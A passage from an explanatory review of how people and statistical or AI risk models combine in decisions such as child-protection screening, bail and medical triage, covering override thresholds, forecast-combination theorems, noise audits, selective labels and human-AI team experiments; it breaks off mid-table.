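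The broken leg is private information, a fact about the case that the person can see but that is missing from the model's data. It is unusually good private information because it is easy to check, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare for a statistician to have estimated its weight from past cinema trips. Most of what a call screener notices is weaker evidence. A caller might hesitate because she is frightened, because she is making it up, or because the line is bad.

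The hotline example shows how good private information has to be to justify overriding the rule. With a miss weighted at 9, the rule is to investigate all 240 referrals in the 15% band. Suppose that in 40 of these calls the screener hears relevant information that the model does not use, and that 20 of those 40 children will come to harm. She could keep only those 40 investigations and cancel the other 200. A colleague who wrongly believes that he can also recognise danger from the calls keeps 40 too, but in effect picks them at random.

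| | Needless investigations | Missed children | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 240 | 204 | 0 | 204 |
| Keep the 40 with the telling cue | 20 | 16 | 164 |
| Keep 40 at random | 34 | 30 | 304 |

The good screener and the bad one each override the default 200 times and could probably give a reason each time. The good screener's overrides save the equivalent of 40 needless investigations, while the bad screener's waste the equivalent of 100.

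The two screeners differ in the risk among the cases they cancel. Of the 200 children whose cases the good screener cancels, 16 will come to harm, which is 8% and below the 10% threshold. Among her colleague's 200, the risk is still 15%. To break even, a screener must include 16 of the 36 endangered children in the 40 cases she keeps, because the risk among the other 200 is then exactly 10%. A random pick of 40 would include six on average. Only records of staff overrides can show whether real screeners find at least 16.

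### Knowledge that changes no decision

A good cue can also be useless if it doesn't change any decision. Suppose the county decides that a miss is as bad as 19 needless investigations, which puts the threshold at 5%. The screener still knows which 40 children have a 50% risk and which 200 have an 8% risk, but all 240 are now above the threshold, so she should investigate every one. Her knowledge no longer has any value, though it was worth as much as avoiding 40 needless investigations when the county treated a miss as equal to 9.

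Shah and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with a computer-checked proof. The value of consulting a person equals the average loss from keeping the model's choice, rather than switching to the best one, after hearing what the person knows. If nothing they could report would move a case across the threshold, that value is zero, no matter how much they improve the prediction.

They tested the idea on chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each read the same 500 images for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of a reader with a condition. For each pairing, the researchers took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth and measured how much the reader added to a computer model's prediction. On average the readers added a lot. When a false alarm and a miss cost the same, the threshold was 50%, and the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to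 be the most useful for the decision. When a false alarm cost five times as much as a miss, the threshold rose to 83%, and in 18 of the 25 pairings the reader's opinion never changed the best decision. Even among the images on which reader and model disagreed most, about 97% of the readings made no difference to that decision.

If an agency can have people review only some of its cases, their time is better spent on cases near the decision threshold than on those near 50%, which people are often inclined to choose because the model's prediction is least certain there. With a threshold of 10%, a supervisor who learns a little more about a referral is more likely to change the decision if its score is 12% than if it is 50%. In the X-ray data, when a miss was counted as five times as bad as a false alarm and radiologists could review a tenth of the images, picking the most uncertain images achieved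 about three quarters of the gain from picking those where a reading was most likely to change the decision. Picking the images closest to the threshold, a simpler method, achieved almost all of that gain.

The result assumes that the costs stay fixed while the person looks at the case. Shah and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for a hotline. A screener who learns that the child is a newborn may not think harm any more likely, but she may well think that missing it would be worse. The information then lowers her threshold for that child without raising her estimate of the probability, so a comparison of predictions would not show its effect.

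### Testing whether experts add information

Before paying staff to review scores, an agency might want to know whether they have useful information the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't show this, because a person can notice something important and still weigh the rest of the evidence badly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of whether an expert uses information that the model lacks. The test pairs cases with identical model inputs, then randomly swaps the expert's two decisions within some of the pairs, and repeats this many times. If the expert uses only the model's inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the swapped versions, that is evidence that the expert is using something else.

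The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, pulse and other recorded facts. The outcome was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who had such an outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 80% of the patients, including 98% of those who had such an outcome. The score's decisions would have been right for 60% of patients, while the doctors' decisions were right for 55%.

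Yet the doctors did know something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome. Without extra information, they would have done so in about 22. That information may have included whether a patient was taking blood-thinning medication, which makes bleeding more dangerous but is not among the score's nine inputs.

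So a score can beat doctors overall even when doctors notice things it leaves out. Per 1,000 patients, admitting those who scored above 1 would have avoided about 52 needless admissions but missed about four more patients who needed care. The score was therefore better only if missing a patient who needs care is less than roughly a dozen times as bad as a needless admission. The published percentages are too rounded to make this figure more precise.

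Alur and colleagues warn that the test does not account for the possibility that a decision affects the outcome. A patient has to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there, so admission may have helped to cause some of the outcomes it seemed to predict. They think the problem is small here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. A positive result shows that a person and an algorithm could make a better decision together, but the agency still has to work out how to combine their judgements.

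### Why combining forecasts can backfire

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining the person's and the machine's forecasts is safe, even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. This includes averaging the forecasts and trusting whichever forecaster is more confident.

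The theorem covers fixed rules that answer yes-or-no questions using only the two forecasters' probabilities, where both kinds of error count equally. A rule is reliable if it never makes more errors than the worse of the two forecasters, whatever the cases are like. This is a very weak requirement, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same forecaster, except when the other is completely certain.

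A small example built with the proof's method shows what goes wrong. A supervisor and a model each assess the risk of 24 referrals, and a risk above 50% leads to an investigation.

| Referrals | Supervisor's forecast | Model's forecast | Children in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0 |

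The supervisor and the model are both calibrated. Each gives five children a 60% chance of being in danger, and three of them are. Each gives the other ten a 30% chance, and again three are. Acting alone, each makes five errors, with two needless investigations and three misses. If their forecasts are averaged, the children in danger all come out at 45%, nobody is investigated, and errors rise to six. Trusting the more confident forecaster for each child also gives six errors, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is.

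Together, the two forecasts would allow a perfect decision, since the children in danger are exactly those to whom neither forecaster gives 0%. But no one could know this from the forecasts alone. The supervisor is calibrated across all her 60% forecasts taken together, but not across only those where the model's forecast is 30%. Investigating whenever either forecast exceeds 50% would produce only four errors here, but by the theorem there are other sets of cases where that rule does worse than both forecasters.

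Peng and colleagues identify two cases in which combining forecasts can help. The first is when the forecasters' errors are independent, which is why a majority vote of many jurors can beat a single juror. A county can't assume independence when the supervisor and the model use the same file. The second is when it is possible to learn from past cases how the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes are related. For that, a hotline would have to record the supervisor's own estimate, preferably before she sees the score, and very few do anything like this.

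The theorem's exception for certainty fits Meehl's example well. One party can make all the ordinary decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because someone who is right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure may be right far less often in the cases where her judgement differs from the model's output.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that combining forecasts usually fails. It also doesn't settle what happens when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, as is normal in child protection. The result doesn't hold under some other ways of scoring forecasts. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, for instance, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the worse of the two. An agency that averages two probabilities can therefore have some confidence that the result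 is a decent probability, but it may still make more wrong decisions by using it.

### When a recommendation becomes a default

Unlike Peng's forecasters, the decision-maker in McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) has a career to worry about. The tool's recommendation becomes a default, and a mistake is worse for her if she went against it. If she closes a referral that the tool recommended for investigation and the child is then hurt, she faces questions that she would have escaped had the tool also recommended closing it.

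They model this by adding a personal penalty, Δ, to the cost of such a mistake. When the tool recommends an investigation, the supervisor's threshold falls from C(FP)/(C(FP) + C(FN)) to

C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN) + Δ).

If a miss costs 9 and the penalty is 10, her threshold drops from 10% to 5%. In the broken-leg example, the good screener gained by cancelling 200 investigations in which the risk was 8%. Any personal penalty worth more than two and a half needless investigations pushes her threshold below 8%, so she lets all 240 go ahead and makes no use of her private information. An outsider would think she was rubber-stamping, although she had listened carefully and was protecting herself. Allegheny County's one-sided rule on written reasons also pushes screeners towards letting investigations go ahead.

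McLaughlin and Spiess derive the penalty from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, as well as from fear of blame. If people compare their results with what they would have got by following the advice, they will regret a bad override more than they enjoy a good one.

In one model of algorithmic advice, there are settings where every possible recommendation provably leads to worse decisions than giving none. That could not happen with a decision-maker who cared only about the outcome and understood the advice, because she could always ignore it. One suggested remedy is for designers to issue the over-followed recommendation less often and to give no recommendation in borderline cases. Withholding a recommendation loses information, but it also frees the person to use her own. If withholding carries no penalty, a designer can always find a set of recommendations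 that does at least as well as both the person alone and the machine alone. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because in the model the designer and the decision-maker both know how their information and the outcome are related.

The best advice can also differ from the best decision. In one of their examples, the person and the machine each see a number between 0 and 1, and harm follows if the numbers add up to at least 1. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a machine deciding alone should act on any number above 0.1. That threshold is nearly useless for advising someone who also has her own number to consider, because the machine would recommend action 90% of the time. Its recommendation is most informative if it switches to action at 0.5.

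McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each player made 25 decisions about fictional applicants. Players saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Whether an applicant was good depended on both. Players knew that all the engineers were good. One version of the algorithm gave the advice that would have been best if it were deciding alone. Another ignored the engineers and gave the best advice about everyone else.

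Players without advice made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With the standalone advice they reached 76.2%, about what the algorithm could have achieved alone. With advice designed around what they already knew, they reached 81.6%, better than either people or the algorithm could do alone. They also overrode this advice more often than the standalone advice, in 26% of decisions against 20%, so an agency that judged its tool by how often staff agreed with it would have picked the version that led to fewer right decisions.

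The researchers could design such good advice because they had invented the applicants and knew exactly how role, personality and quality were related. A real agency usually has only its past decisions. For that situation, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on people's mistakes. With a 10% threshold, a hotline's tool would recommend investigating the types of referral in which more than 10% of the children whom staff had screened out later came to harm. It would make no recommendation where staff already decide well. The method needs reliable outcomes for children whom nobody visited, which are the hardest to obtain.

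### A limited supply of overrides

The analysis so far treats each override as a separate choice. In practice, a manager will soon question a caseworker who overrides the default every day, and a housing programme place given to one family is not available to the next. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period. Each day she sees how much good an override would do and decides whether to use one.

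Her best policy is another threshold. She should override when today's gain exceeds the value of having one more override for the remaining days. With two days and one override left, that value is the gain she can expect tomorrow. Suppose an override is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6 each day. Tomorrow's expected gain is 5, so she should use the override today if it is worth 6, which happens half the time. If an override is instead worth 1 on nine days out of ten and 41 on the tenth, the expected gain is still 5, but she should use it today only one time in ten. When rare cases matter far more than the rest, as when an override gets somebody out of immediate danger, a good caseworker will hardly ever use her discretion early on.

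Multiplying all the gains by ten would change neither answer, since the threshold would rise tenfold too. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of days and overrides. A good caseworker's override rate is therefore a poor guide to how much good her overrides do. Two offices with the same rate may benefit very differently from their overrides.

The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the usual pattern of placements and counted departures from it as overrides. After a week in which more households than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if it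 would normally have got transitional housing. This fits the idea that people use discretion more freely when the downsides are smaller, though almost any theory of scarcity would predict the same.

The odds of an override were also about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model predicts more overrides early in the week when no single case is likely to matter far more than the rest. But a household that has waited all weekend may be worse off by Monday, and Pokharel and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations. The records also do not show how much any override helped.

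If an agency caps monthly overrides, the model implies that a caseworker with one left should sometimes accept a default she knows is wrong, because a worse error may come up before the month ends.

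## Comparisons of people and models predicting separately

A caseworker's override helps only if she is right that the default is wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested such confidence by having people and formulas predict the same outcomes separately and comparing their errors.

### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's 1954 book contains the best-known defence of human judgement, the broken-leg example, but it also did much to discredit that judgement. Meehl collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how a psychiatric patient would respond to treatment. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

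The dispute was over how to combine evidence, not who collects it. A clinician could interview a patient, rate his hostility and enter the rating into the formula along with his age and history. Meehl argued that the formula would usually combine those facts better than the clinician would.

A later review by William Grove and colleagues, published in 2000, covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, where the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper. Clinicians' experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting a person mainly supplies useful private information.

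The pattern also holds for crime. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 41 studies in 2006 and judged formulas "clearly superior" to clinicians at predicting violence and other offending, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020).

### Disagreement over identical cases

Formulas have the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts, which people often fail to do. Psychologists call this unwanted variation noise, and an organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which many of its professionals judge the same cases independently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one in their book *Noise* (2021). Underwriters at an insurance company each set premiums for the same few customers. Managers expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average quote, but the median difference was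 55%. At that rate, if one underwriter quotes $10,000, another might quote $17,600.

The audit measured how closely the underwriters agreed, which did not require knowing what the customers would later claim. It therefore could not identify the best underwriter, but it showed that many of the premiums must have been substantially wrong, since two quotes that far apart for the same customer cannot both be right.

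The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes the same problem in courts, where judges differ in how they treat similar defendants and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that some of the variation between judges may come from different thresholds rather than different predictions, so auditors would also have to ask judges for their probability estimates.

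If errors are squared, the cost of noise is easy to calculate. Over many judgements of the same case,

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the distance between the average judgement and the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements around their average. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%. Judges whose estimates average exactly 30% but have a standard deviation of 12 points have an average squared error of 144. A crude formula that always says 38% has an error of 64, so it beats people who are right on average. Averaging four judges' independent estimates would halve the noise to 6 points and bring the error down to 36, which beats the formula, but no court could afford four judges for every bail hearing.

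People also seem to use less of the evidence than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. American courts that claimed to weigh up to 13 factors in trademark disputes appeared to rely on two. If a person's judgement amounts to a short rule plus noise, a computer can apply the same rule without the noise.

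### How well justice tools predict

A tool can easily be more consistent than a person, but the tools that courts use are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of three reviews of validation studies, which compare a tool's scores with what people went on to do.

| Tools reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
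| The same nine, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries, any offence | 0.66 on average |
| The same nine, violent offences | 0.72 on average |
| The same nine, sexual offences | 0.74 on average |

A tool at 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing, while one at 0.75 is about as good as the Allegheny model. The wider range across all the sentencing studies is probably partly due to chance, since small samples give erratic results.

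These studies measure accuracy against an imperfect record. Rearrest, like removal from home, is only a proxy, and it depends partly on how many police officers an area has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which don't depend on police resources. A tool's AUC also cannot show whether the tool predicts more accurately than the people it is meant to help, because that comparison requires giving people the same task.

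### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared predictions by members of the public with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, listing sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions nearly matched COMPAS, which draws on 137 facts.

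The result attracted attention partly because American courts can exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out for themselves. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the near tie as evidence that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had been unusually easy because participants were told after each answer whether they had been right. They reran it with 645 people and withheld this feedback from some of them. They also asked some participants to predict a rarer outcome, rearrest for a violent crime. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

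| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

For any rearrest, the original finding held even without feedback. For violent rearrest, participants without feedback were wrong in 40 cases out of 100, far worse than COMPAS or someone who always answered no. At most 11 of those errors can have been failures to predict a violent rearrest, so in at least 29 cases they predicted one that did not happen. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was, but only participants who received feedback learned to predict fewer rearrests, and they did so gradually. In the original experiment, almost half the defendants were rearrested, so a tendency to overpredict rearrest did little harm to accuracy.

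Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have scored 89%, the same as COMPAS, so ranking is a better test here. Lin and colleagues used data from another tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which covers matters such as employment and drug use. When participants saw only a defendant's age, sex and number of arrests, they ranked people about as well as a simple statistical model did. When they saw ten more risk factors, the model's ranking improved and the participants' ranking hardly changed. In one group of people on probation, the half whom participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who were later sent back to prison or jail. A half picked at random would have contained 50%. The half ranked riskiest by the existing tool contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own model contained 80%.

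So the near tie depended on a common outcome and a handful of simple facts, and feedback becomes important when the outcome is rare. Bail judges seldom get any. They may never hear what happened to the people they released, and they cannot learn what the people they jailed would have done. Lin and colleagues suggest asking judges to record their risk estimates and then telling them the outcomes. They expect this to correct overprediction more easily than poor ranking of defendants by risk.

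Neither experiment tested whether private information improves predictions, because participants read summaries that contained only relevant facts. Finding out whether the other things judges see and hear in court improve their predictions requires studying the decisions of working judges.

### Why judges are hard to score

Researchers who compare a model with working judges run into the problem of selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a company he advised that made small loans. The company's records showed whether an applicant repaid only if a loan officer had approved the loan. The records could therefore test the model when it rejected an application that an officer had approved, but not when it approved one that an officer had rejected.

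Suppose, for example, that 200 defendants seeking bail look identical on paper. A judge releases 150 of them, and 15 miss their court dates, a rate of 10%. A model recommends releasing all 200. If the judge chose whom to jail at random, about five of the other 50 would also have missed court. If she jailed them because each had told her he was leaving the country, all 50 might have. The failure rate under the model's policy could therefore be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 50 would have missed court, to 32.5%, if all of them would have.

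Some researchers assume that people who were jailed would have behaved like released people with the same score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac did this for a sentencing tool in Virginia. Their result suggested that always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this result as tentative.

The other difficulty is omitted payoffs, which are aims a judge may have that the score does not measure. A decision that looks like a bad prediction may therefore be deliberate. If a judge sends a low-risk offender to prison because the crime was serious, she has not misjudged his risk, but a researcher who treats every decision as a forecast will count her decision as an error.

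### Rearranging the jail population in New York

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues addressed both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They chose bail decisions in New York City because judges there were supposed to consider mainly whether the defendant would return to court, which limited the room for other aims. To deal with the missing outcomes, they made use of two facts: the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

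In a hypothetical example, two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 miss court. Researchers then use a model to pick the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900, and count them as jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, then 70 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 800. Using the model this way would jail as many people as the strict judge did, and 30 fewer people would miss court. The comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the model is applied only to people who were actually released.

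The method can only add people to those the lenient judge jailed. To estimate what would happen if the model released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions about those people, and they tried several.

In the study, strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions, rather than to predict what defendants would do, also did better than the judges. This fits the noise explanation, because the model kept the judges' usual priorities without their inconsistency.

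In the simulations, the predictive model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure does not represent an equal fall in offences such as robbery. Both figures are upper limits that assume the model makes every decision. The model uses a sequence of decision trees, a more advanced method than the points systems most courts use.

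### Weaker assumptions about judges

The comparison still rests on strong assumptions about what judges want and know. Rambachan (2022) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that pooling all the judges' decisions means assuming that they share the same preferences, that these preferences do not vary with the defendant's characteristics, and that all the judges have equally good private information. He dropped these assumptions and reanalysed New York decisions from 2008 to 2013 one judge at a time.

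His test detects cases where a judge has ranked people's risk in the wrong order. A judge who predicts well and applies one threshold releases people below it and jails people above it, so the average risk in any group she releases must be lower than in any group she jails, whatever private information she uses. Suppose half of the people she releases who have missed court several times before miss it again, while the decisions of more lenient judges imply that at most 30% of the people she jails with clean records would have failed to appear. No single threshold, strict or lenient, can explain that pattern.

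The test assumes that some characteristics matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. Rambachan allows a judge to apply different thresholds to defendants of different races, for example, but not to defendants with different histories of missing court. If every characteristic could affect her preferences, any set of decisions could be rational, and no data could prove her wrong. Researchers therefore can't call a judge's decision a mistake without assuming something about what she was entitled to care about.

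Even on these terms, Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. They treated the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants too similarly. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's for only those two groups never made results worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a measure combining missed court dates with the number of people jailed. Replacing all of their decisions had mixed effects, and could make results as much as 25% worse, depending on how much weight the measure gave to jailing. These figures are cautious because they assume the worst case that the data allow. They support automating some judges' decisions in the extreme cases, which is a much narrower conclusion than the headline figures from 2018 suggest.

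### A stricter tool in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal history, did worse than judges deciding alone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial of the tool. Judges chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. In 943 of the cases the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, so the researchers could compare the judges' own decisions with the tool's recommendations.

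| | Tool: signature bond | Tool: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The tool would have required cash bail in 36% of these cases, and the judges required it in 25%. As in D'Amour's loan example, the records are most informative where the tool was stricter than the judge. In the 195 cases where only the tool would have required bail, the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. The selective-labels problem affects only defendants for whom the judge required bail, and it is worst for the 89 whom the tool would have released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results possible given those unknown outcomes. Even with this uncertainty, the tool clearly had more false positives, meaning defendants who would have had to find bail money although they would not have offended or missed court.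 The tool and the judges did not differ clearly in false negatives.

Whether the judges or the tool did better overall depends on how bad each type of error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judges did better if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, they did better if a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as missing a crime. If missing a violent crime is ten times as bad as a needless bail order, the data don't show which did better, because the range of possible results is too wide. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the tool.

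The Dane County and New York results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and his colleagues compared the judges and the model at the same rate of jailing, so their comparison tested which ranked defendants better. In Dane County, a fixed formula turned the tool's scores into recommendations based partly on how much risk the county would tolerate, so some of the tool's strictness may come from the threshold rather than the predictions. Only about 5% of the defendants went on to commit a new violent crime, so on that measure almost any extra bail order counts as a false positive. A higher threshold might have produced a different result with the same scores. Still, if the county had handed these decisions to the tool as it stood, it would have imposed many more needless bail orders.

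### Language models as risk raters

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and its decisions were worse than the judges' too. The test measured accuracy, but the model was from 2024 or earlier. Much of the newer work on language models and risk compares the models' ratings with experts' ratings, often because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

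*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) used 18 questions and answers about the security practices of an invented technology company. Fifty security and IT professionals and five language models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The two sets of ratings mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Senior professionals gave higher ratings than their juniors, averaging 3.87 against 3.12.

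Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk and need human oversight, but their data show only that the models gave lower ratings than the professionals did. The company was fictional, so nobody can check whether it suffered a breach, and the researchers had written mostly reassuring answers for it. A rating of 4 also has no fixed meaning, unlike a 4% chance of a breach within a year. The professionals disagreed among themselves too. Their ratings of a given answer had an average standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between their average rating and the models'. Replacing one professional with another could easily change a rating more than replacing a professional with a model. The models' average ratings also varied, from 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5.

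For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI systems of increasing ability would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts gave figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The researchers also simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas.

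The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the real experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The method multiplies the factors together, so these gaps compound. If three of the quantities were each half the real experts' figure, the expected damage would be an eighth of theirs. The real and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

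Here again nobody knows who was right, since the questions were partly about future AI abilities and attacks. But incoherent estimates can be identified without knowing the outcomes. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less added risk from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. One of the real experts gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently having ignored that value. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but this may not mean they were more reliable, since all five personas ran on one model and may have shared its mistakes.

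### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy. Organisers ask for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and later score every answer. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% is penalised 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. She does best on average by giving her honest probability, so she has no reason to let her values affect her answer. The result normally becomes known whatever anyone predicted, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

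Machines have improved quickly at estimating the probability of public events, and people are no longer much better at it. Murray and colleagues cite 2024 work by Danny Halawi and colleagues as showing that language models could produce reasonable but not superhuman forecasts. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well as teams of professional forecasters in contests on the website Metaculus.

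Tournament questions are mostly about elections, prices, wars and other events on which people and models can both use published information. A hotline supervisor has to judge one family from a phone call and a set of confidential records. A model that forecasts elections well may or may not judge such a case well.

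## Laboratory experiments on people who are shown a score

A supervisor who sees a risk score may use it to correct a hunch, ignore it, or accept it without thinking about the family. Comparing people and models separately shows which predicts better, but not how people use a score. To study that, researchers give cases with known answers to people alone, to a model alone, and to people who see the model's output.

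The design needs to compare people working alone, people working with the model, and the model working alone. If people do better with the model than without it, the model helps them. They may still add nothing to it, because the model might have done better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of them.

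| | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI helped people with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by copying all its answers. With the birds, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

### A hundred experiments pooled

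Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale they used Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction, is

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people using AI scored lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a difference of 2.3 points. People using AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64).

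People working with AI did better than either alone on tasks where people beat the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI beat people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, human review adds accuracy mainly where people already outperform the model. But formulas have usually matched or beaten people at predicting reoffending and violence. The AI systems in these experiments also date from 2023 or earlier, so people probably outperform AI on fewer of the tasks now.

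The average is a poor forecast for any particular office, because almost all of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as risk decisions do, had a g of −0.27. Tasks such as writing text had a g of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Where the accuracy goes

People lose the model's advantage when they disagree with it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined such disagreements in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and other matters. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

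Scaled to 1,000 cases, these rates give roughly the following numbers of correct answers.

| | AI right, person wrong (210 cases) | Person right, AI wrong (130 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the AI | 0 | 130 | 130 |
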